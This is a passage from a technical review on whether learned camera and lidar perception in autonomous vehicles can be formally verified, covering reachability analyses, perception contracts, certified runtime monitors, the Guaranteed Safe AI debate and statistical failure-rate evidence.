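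One experiment on benign noise involved driving a car with a weak engine up a hill, using images whose contrast or blur varied. The car provably reaches the top when contrast is between 0.3 and 2 times the original. A program generated all the images, including the noise, so the experiment did not test a real camera.

### A side marking mistaken for the centreline

Perception can also fail when the sensor works perfectly. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) looked for such failures in a taxiing network that takes 360×200-pixel colour images.

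They divided sideways position, heading and distance along the runway (from 100 to 250 metres) into a grid of about a million states. The flight simulator X-Plane drew the image for each state, and the network and controller turned it into a steering command. Software then worked backwards from the runway's edges, much as RoVer-CoRe does, to find every state from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The result is an approximation, not a proof, because the method samples the commands only at the grid points. But the method needs no mathematical description of the camera and can handle a full-size network.

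Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. If a starting state was unsafe only with the network's estimates, perception had to be the cause. Many of these states were near the runway's edges, where the camera has little of the runway in view if the aircraft points outwards. More were on the right than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from the right side.

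They also compared a morning with an evening at 9 p.m. and found that neither was safer everywhere.

| Starting position | Morning | 9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 110-metre point of the runway, right of the centreline | leaves the runway | stays on the runway |
| 190-metre point of the runway, near the left edge | stays on the runway | leaves the runway |

At 110 metres, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it. When the researchers covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied correctly. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error. They confirmed this by blending the bright morning marking into the night image. The darker they made it, the smaller the position error became. At 190 metres, darkness made performance worse, because the network could no longer detect the centreline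 properly.

The danger comes from a combination of conditions, as with low sun in the landing contracts, so an average error for each time of day would not reveal either location. A rule that allowed taxiing only in daylight would prevent the failure at 190 metres but not the one at 110 metres.

Random testing took an average of 145 simulated runs to produce this failure once. Computing the unsafe states took about 6.5 hours, mostly for drawing images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

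The method also found failures in a robot that navigates offices by camera. The robot repeatedly drove into one wall, but stopped choosing routes through it when the researchers gave it the colour of another wall. The robot also drove into a glass door through which the floor beyond was visible. Both studies used images from a photorealistic simulator, so some of these failures may not occur with a real camera, and a real camera may cause others.

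### Checking a verified model at a new site

Once engineers have verified a model, they can collect data where the vehicle will operate and check whether the model still fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines verification with this check. The method replaces each probability in a table of error probabilities with a confidence interval, which makes the loop an interval Markov model. A model checker then calculates the probability of success for the worst values within the intervals. Data from the new site show how likely the actual probabilities there are to lie within the intervals.

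Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10 of 200 images at the original site. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate is 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. If the car crashes when the detector misses the obstacle in two consecutive images, and the misses are independent, the crash probability at the upper end of that interval is 0.09², or 0.8 per cent. The engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the car is safe in at least 99.2 per cent of such encounters.

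At the new site, they take 100 images. Before looking at them, they treat every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then they update this belief using the data:

| Misses in 100 images at the new site | Probability that the miss rate is between 2.4 and 9.0% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 86% |
| 12 | 12% |

With 5 misses, there is an 86 per cent probability that the car is safe in at least 99.2 per cent of encounters. Even if it always crashed in the other 14 per cent of cases, its overall probability of safety would be at least 0.86 × 0.992, or 85 per cent. With 12 misses, the old proof guarantees almost nothing at the new site. The engineers could choose wider intervals, which would be more likely to fit the new site, but the worst case within them would be worse.

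Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. Model checking gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 58 per cent. In four tests under unchanged conditions, the calculated probability that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 per cent. Taken at face value, the highest of these gives an overall guarantee of 45 per cent (0.78 × 0.58), although the vehicle succeeded in every run.

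In each of ten tests with a constant error added to the estimates, the probability that the model applied was zero. These were easy cases, because the vehicle's success rate had already fallen to 51 per cent or less. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not clearly classify those conditions as inside or outside the model. A site where the success rate had dropped from 100 to 80 per cent would be a more useful test.

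The reported probabilities also do not fully match the theorem, which requires the model to fit in all states at once. Peper and colleagues instead calculate a probability for each state and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Up to half of the states can therefore have a lower probability than the one reported. Even if every state had a probability of 78 per cent, the probability that the model fits in two states at once would be only 61 per cent if their data were independent.

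They also applied the method to images of the car on a hill, with random noise in the pixels. The model checker guaranteed success with a probability of 99.9 per cent, but of the two starting states they report, one is only about four steps from the goal, with the car already at top speed, and the other is even closer. As with exchangeability, the check at the new site covers only conditions like those in which engineers collected the data.

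### The assumptions that papers state

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety. They describe the role of assumptions with a simple rule:

proof about the model + assumptions that hold in reality ⇒ guarantee for the real system.

One assumption in the proof for the racing car was that every lidar beam returns. That assumption was false in the uncovered hallway, so the proof guaranteed nothing there.

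The researchers found 423 assumptions in the 104 papers and sorted them by subject. Some belonged to more than one category, so there were 637 labels in total.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model and its validity, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| Surroundings, people, faults and external tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
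| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Assumptions about perception supported safety guarantees less often than they supported guarantees about performance or feasibility. The survey concludes that many papers rely on accurate sensing without saying so. The 8.5 per cent figure covers control systems of all kinds, not camera-based systems specifically, and the survey probably under-represents work on perception. Some assumptions about sensors may also have been counted under the broad category of modelling.

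Li and colleagues counted the assumptions that papers state, not how often anyone tests them. They recommend that papers specify limits on sensor noise, delays and missing readings, and show how the guarantee changes as these limits tighten or loosen. For the racing car, this analysis could have shown how many beams can go missing before the proof fails.

Several recent camera-based proofs have not yet been tested in the way the hallway example was. The closed-loop analyses by Geng and colleagues (2025) and Akinwande and colleagues (2026) use simulated images. So does the work of Peper and colleagues, who plan to apply their method to physical systems, including racing drones and aircraft that land by camera.

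## Can learned perception be formally verified, or only statistically assured?

Every closed-loop proof described so far either assumes something about the camera or lidar or replaces it with a model. Several researchers think this is unavoidable because nobody can formally prove that learned perception is correct. Their argument has three premises:

1. A formal proof needs a formal statement of the property it proves.
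2. Perception is correct if its output matches the scene in front of the sensor, so correctness is a relation between an image and the world.
3. Nobody has a formal statement of that relation for real scenes.

If all three are true, nobody can prove perception correct, and better verification software will not change that.

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues write in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) that the correctness of perception models is "hard if not impossible to specify". Astorga and colleagues write that there is "no formal specification of which images correspond to which groundtruth". Mitra and colleagues conclude that software for verifying neural networks cannot establish conformance to a perception contract. Sayan Mitra is an author of all three papers, so these opinions are not independent, but other groups agree. Khlaaf and Ryan, in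 *Verification of the learned model*, describe the specifications of camera and lidar perception as "not amenable to formalisation".

Nobody has such a specification today, but one may still be possible. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. But verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete, and tools verify many of them, so this result alone does not rule out proofs for particular systems.

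### Proof relative to a model

One reply is that every proof about a physical object is a proof about a model of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a general programme for AI safety on such proofs. Developers would supply a model of the world, a formal safety requirement and a verifier that shows that the AI system meets the requirement in the model. The paper cites bridge design as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

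Their outline for an autonomous vehicle, like the one-line requirement for the emergency brake, applies to the whole vehicle rather than to its object detector. It includes a ranked set of driving rules, formal models of other road users and the weather, and monitors that check the models' assumptions during the drive. They report no proof for a car of this kind.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the calculations behind bridges estimate how likely a bridge is to fail but don't guarantee that it won't. The comparison with perception is also weak because a bridge engineer can load a steel sample until it breaks and then design for twice the expected load, but nobody knows what a safety factor of two would mean for images of a road.

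Dalrymple and colleagues themselves show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a car that takes 20 images per second, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees a probability of only 30 per cent for one minute of driving. To guarantee 99 per cent for an hour, ε must be about one in 7 million. This limit must also hold at each step regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Engineers have to justify ε with measurements of the real sensor, so the guarantee for the real car is statistical even though the proof about the model is not.

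Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough.

### Accurate but inexact models

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact value. The model therefore needs to be a sound over-approximation of the real world, not a perfect copy.

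For a camera, however, the over-approximation has to contain every image that can occur and still leave the network a task it can solve. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the generated cameras in the taxiing and braking proofs. Level 5 uses no world model, so the requirement has to hold in every possible world. They suggest that engineers may want level 5 for sensors. Taken literally, that would require a network to estimate the car's position from any picture, even a completely black one.

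A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. The first objection is too broad, since geometric models of simple scenes are both sound and useful, but it is reasonable for cameras on open roads. The second applies only to an unconditional guarantee. If a proof assumes dry roads and clear visibility, it makes sense to check for both while the car is driving.

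Dickson also points out that a proof about the real world needs data on the initial conditions. The defence is that ranges are enough, but in a self-driving car those ranges usually come from perception. If the software assumes that an obstacle is 40 to 45 metres away when it is 30, the proof starts from the wrong set of states.

Dickson also discusses the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified its onboard software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

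Dickson says the programme's advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe calls this unfair, because the safety requirement may itself include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proven upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone can justify the world model. For camera perception, Dickson has the stronger case so far, since none of the studies with generated images proved that its generator covers the images a real camera would produce. But he too expects formal verification to make cars safer, by having the vehicle generate and check proofs about its approximate world model on board.

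### A contract leaves a claim that engineers can test

With a perception contract, engineers have to prove only that perception is accurate enough for a particular controller and vehicle, not that it is correct. Hsieh and colleagues see a further advantage in analysing the whole system. Because a vehicle moves smoothly, it can often tolerate an occasional wrong output, whereas a proof about the network alone has to account for every misleading image near a valid one.

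But "the estimate is within 3 metres of the actual distance" is still a relation between an image and the world, so the third premise applies to it too. In their overview of methods, Mitra and colleagues classify the guarantee from contracts as non-probabilistic, which is right only if we assume the network satisfies its contract. Hsieh and colleagues offer statistical evidence that it does.

The advantage is that the remaining claim is specific enough to test with a camera and a tape measure. A single estimate that is off by 4 metres would refute it.

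Some checks during operation do not even need the ground truth. Mitra and colleagues describe a monitor for the taxiing system that uses only the sequence of estimates. The lane-keeping example illustrates how this can work. The controller there moves the car sideways by a fifth of the estimated offset, and a disturbance can add up to 5 centimetres per step. If the car starts exactly in the lane centre, its distance from the centre after k steps is at most

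0.2 |y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ| + 0.05k metres,

where y₁ to yₖ are the estimates. As long as this stays at or below 0.8 after every step, the car is within its limit, whether the estimates are right or wrong. But the disturbance alone could use up the whole 80 centimetres in 16 steps. After that, the monitor needs a new, reliable position, and the car has to get it from a sensor.

### Scenes that engineers design themselves

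A specification may be possible where people control the scene, although nobody can specify every image of an open road. For example, a robot might dock at a square marker 20 centimetres wide. A drawing defines the marker, and geometry relates its image to the robot's distance, so a correct distance estimate can be defined precisely. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the marker appears 100 pixels wide from 2 metres away, and an error of one pixel in its width changes the distance estimate by about 2 centimetres.

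The specification still depends on conditions at the site. A half-size copy of the marker at half the distance produces the same image, so the site must not contain one. The marker also has to be clean, lit and fully in view. Staff can enforce these conditions at a loading dock but not on a public road. Known geometry is not enough either, since Ivanov and colleagues knew the dimensions of their hallway and reflective surfaces still caused crashes.

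Another objection is that a learned network may be unnecessary in such a setting. Khlaaf and Ryan note that existing proof techniques suit well-specified problems, which engineers could also solve with ordinary programs. For example, a conventional program can find a printed marker, although a network might work better in blur or poor light.

### Evidence that a small program can check

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to keep complex perception software out of the part of the system that engineers have to verify. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, proposes an action and supplies evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

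Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, cannot be simple enough to verify, avoid needless braking and prevent most collisions all at once. For example, a monitor that brakes only when 90 per cent of the lidar points are close misses a motorcycle. If the threshold is lowered to 10 per cent, snowflakes can stop the car on an empty road. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles needs complex software of its own.

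In their design, the controller filters out the snow and passes on a selection of the remaining lidar points. The lidar has signed each point electronically, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent them. The monitor then checks that

- no point is closer than the car's stopping distance,
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane's cross-section, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed a fixed size.

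Each point is evidence of a clear line of sight from the lidar to where the pulse was reflected. If the monitor accepts the points, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. Verifying large programs takes far more work. Jackson and colleagues cite the operating-system kernel seL4, whose roughly 10,000 lines took 25 to 30 person-years to verify.

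In tests of the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, confetti stood in for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. When the controller was made to mistake the cables for snow and remove them, gaps remained among the points, and the monitor blocked the car. Such a filtering error can therefore cause a needless stop, but it cannot make the monitor accept a path with large gaps in the evidence. This protection does not require a definition of snow, branches or motorcycles.

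The proof relies on the lidar's measurements. A pulse that never returns is harmless here because it leaves a gap in the data, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' car treated missing beams as open space. But if an obstacle's polished surface deflects a pulse and the pulse returns by a longer path, the lidar shows a clear line of sight through the obstacle.

The gaps between lidar points are another limit. Rows 2 degrees apart are 87 centimetres apart at a distance of 25 metres, so a person lying on the road could fit between them. Requiring smaller gaps would make the monitor reject every set of points from that distance. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so the car may brake needlessly, which can itself be dangerous. Locating the lane requires a separate certificate based on camera images, whose monitor Jackson and colleagues had not yet verified.

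*Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) applies two run-time checks to a network that estimates an object's pose (its position and orientation) from a partial three-dimensional scan. The first tests whether the estimate fits the scan and the object's known shape. The second tests whether the scan contains enough information to rule out every other pose. The paper proves that any estimate passing both checks is within a stated distance of the ground truth.

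Both checks are necessary. If a cup's handle is out of view, the cup can be turned to many angles without changing the scan, so an estimate can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) checks only whether estimates fit the data and therefore claims no formal guarantee.

The checks can also improve the network. Talak and colleagues first trained it on simulated data, and it performed poorly on real scans. They then trained it, without human labels, on the outputs that fitted the data. In many cases, nearly all outputs eventually passed this check.

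This method suits a robot that handles known objects, but a car cannot have a three-dimensional model of every pedestrian. Checking one detected object also does not show that the detector has found all the others. Missed objects are especially difficult to rule out with camera images, because no small set of pixels shows that nobody is on the road, whereas a set of lidar points can be direct evidence of empty space.

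### A failure rate, as for hardware

On the statistical view, engineers should treat learned perception the way manufacturers treat brake hoses. Manufacturers test hoses to estimate how often they fail, rather than proving that they never will, and design the brakes so that one failure does not disable them all. Engineers should likewise measure how often perception fails, state their confidence and the test conditions, and design the vehicle to cope with that failure rate.

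Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple version of this approach. If a vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. That is optimistic, because the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate after such a test is three per million miles. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

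The comparison with hardware is weakest where perception errors are systematic. Brake hoses burst at different times in different cars, but every copy of a network makes the same mistake when it receives the same image. Suppose a network misreads one junction whenever the sun is low, and one in 100,000 of the fleet's trips passes through it then. The fleet's failure rate is one in 100,000 trips. But a commuter who drives through the junction every sunny evening encounters the failure every time, and a second copy of the network in the car would not help.

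Conditions also change after the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them. The failure rate measured in the tests may then no longer apply.

They conclude that strong guarantees need both a model of the world and tests. But changing conditions can invalidate a proof just as they can a measured failure rate. A model still helps because it can make its assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to check.

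Jackson and colleagues recommend a safety case, a structured argument in which each step has its own justification. Engineers might prove that the code meets its specification, while experts inspect the sensors and justify the assumptions about the surroundings. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case lacks the scientific basis of a statistical test, but it can include knowledge of the design that a purely statistical test does not use.

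### One claim in four forms

Different versions of the claim "this car stops before the obstacle" need different evidence. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, takes 20 images per second and brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is 30 metres or less. With the braking force from the earlier example, it needs just under 26 metres to stop.

If the estimate never exceeds the actual distance by more than 3 metres, the car brakes whenever it takes an image from 27 metres or closer. It travels at most 1 metre between images, so if it starts more than 27 metres away, it takes the first such image more than 26 metres from the obstacle and stops in time.

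| Form | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | This car stops before every obstacle. | A formal definition of every possible obstacle and sensor reading, which nobody has, and a proof that covers them all |
| Relative to a model | In the model, the car stops for every image the generator can produce with the sun between 0 and 90 degrees above the horizon. | A completed proof; for use on the road, also tests of how well the generator and the braking equations match the real camera and car |
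| Conditional on a contract | The car stops if no estimate exceeds the actual distance by more than 3 metres. | The short proof above and brake tests; to show that the condition holds, also images with measured distances |
| Probabilistic | With 95 per cent confidence, the car fails to stop in at most 1 of 1,000 approaches. | About 3,000 independent approaches without a failure, with the same software and in the conditions in which the car will operate |

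Engineers can combine the last two forms. If they measure the actual distance throughout 3,000 independent approaches and never find an estimate more than 3 metres too long, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets the contract in at least 99.9 per cent of such approaches. The proof then shows that the car stops in every approach where the contract is met.
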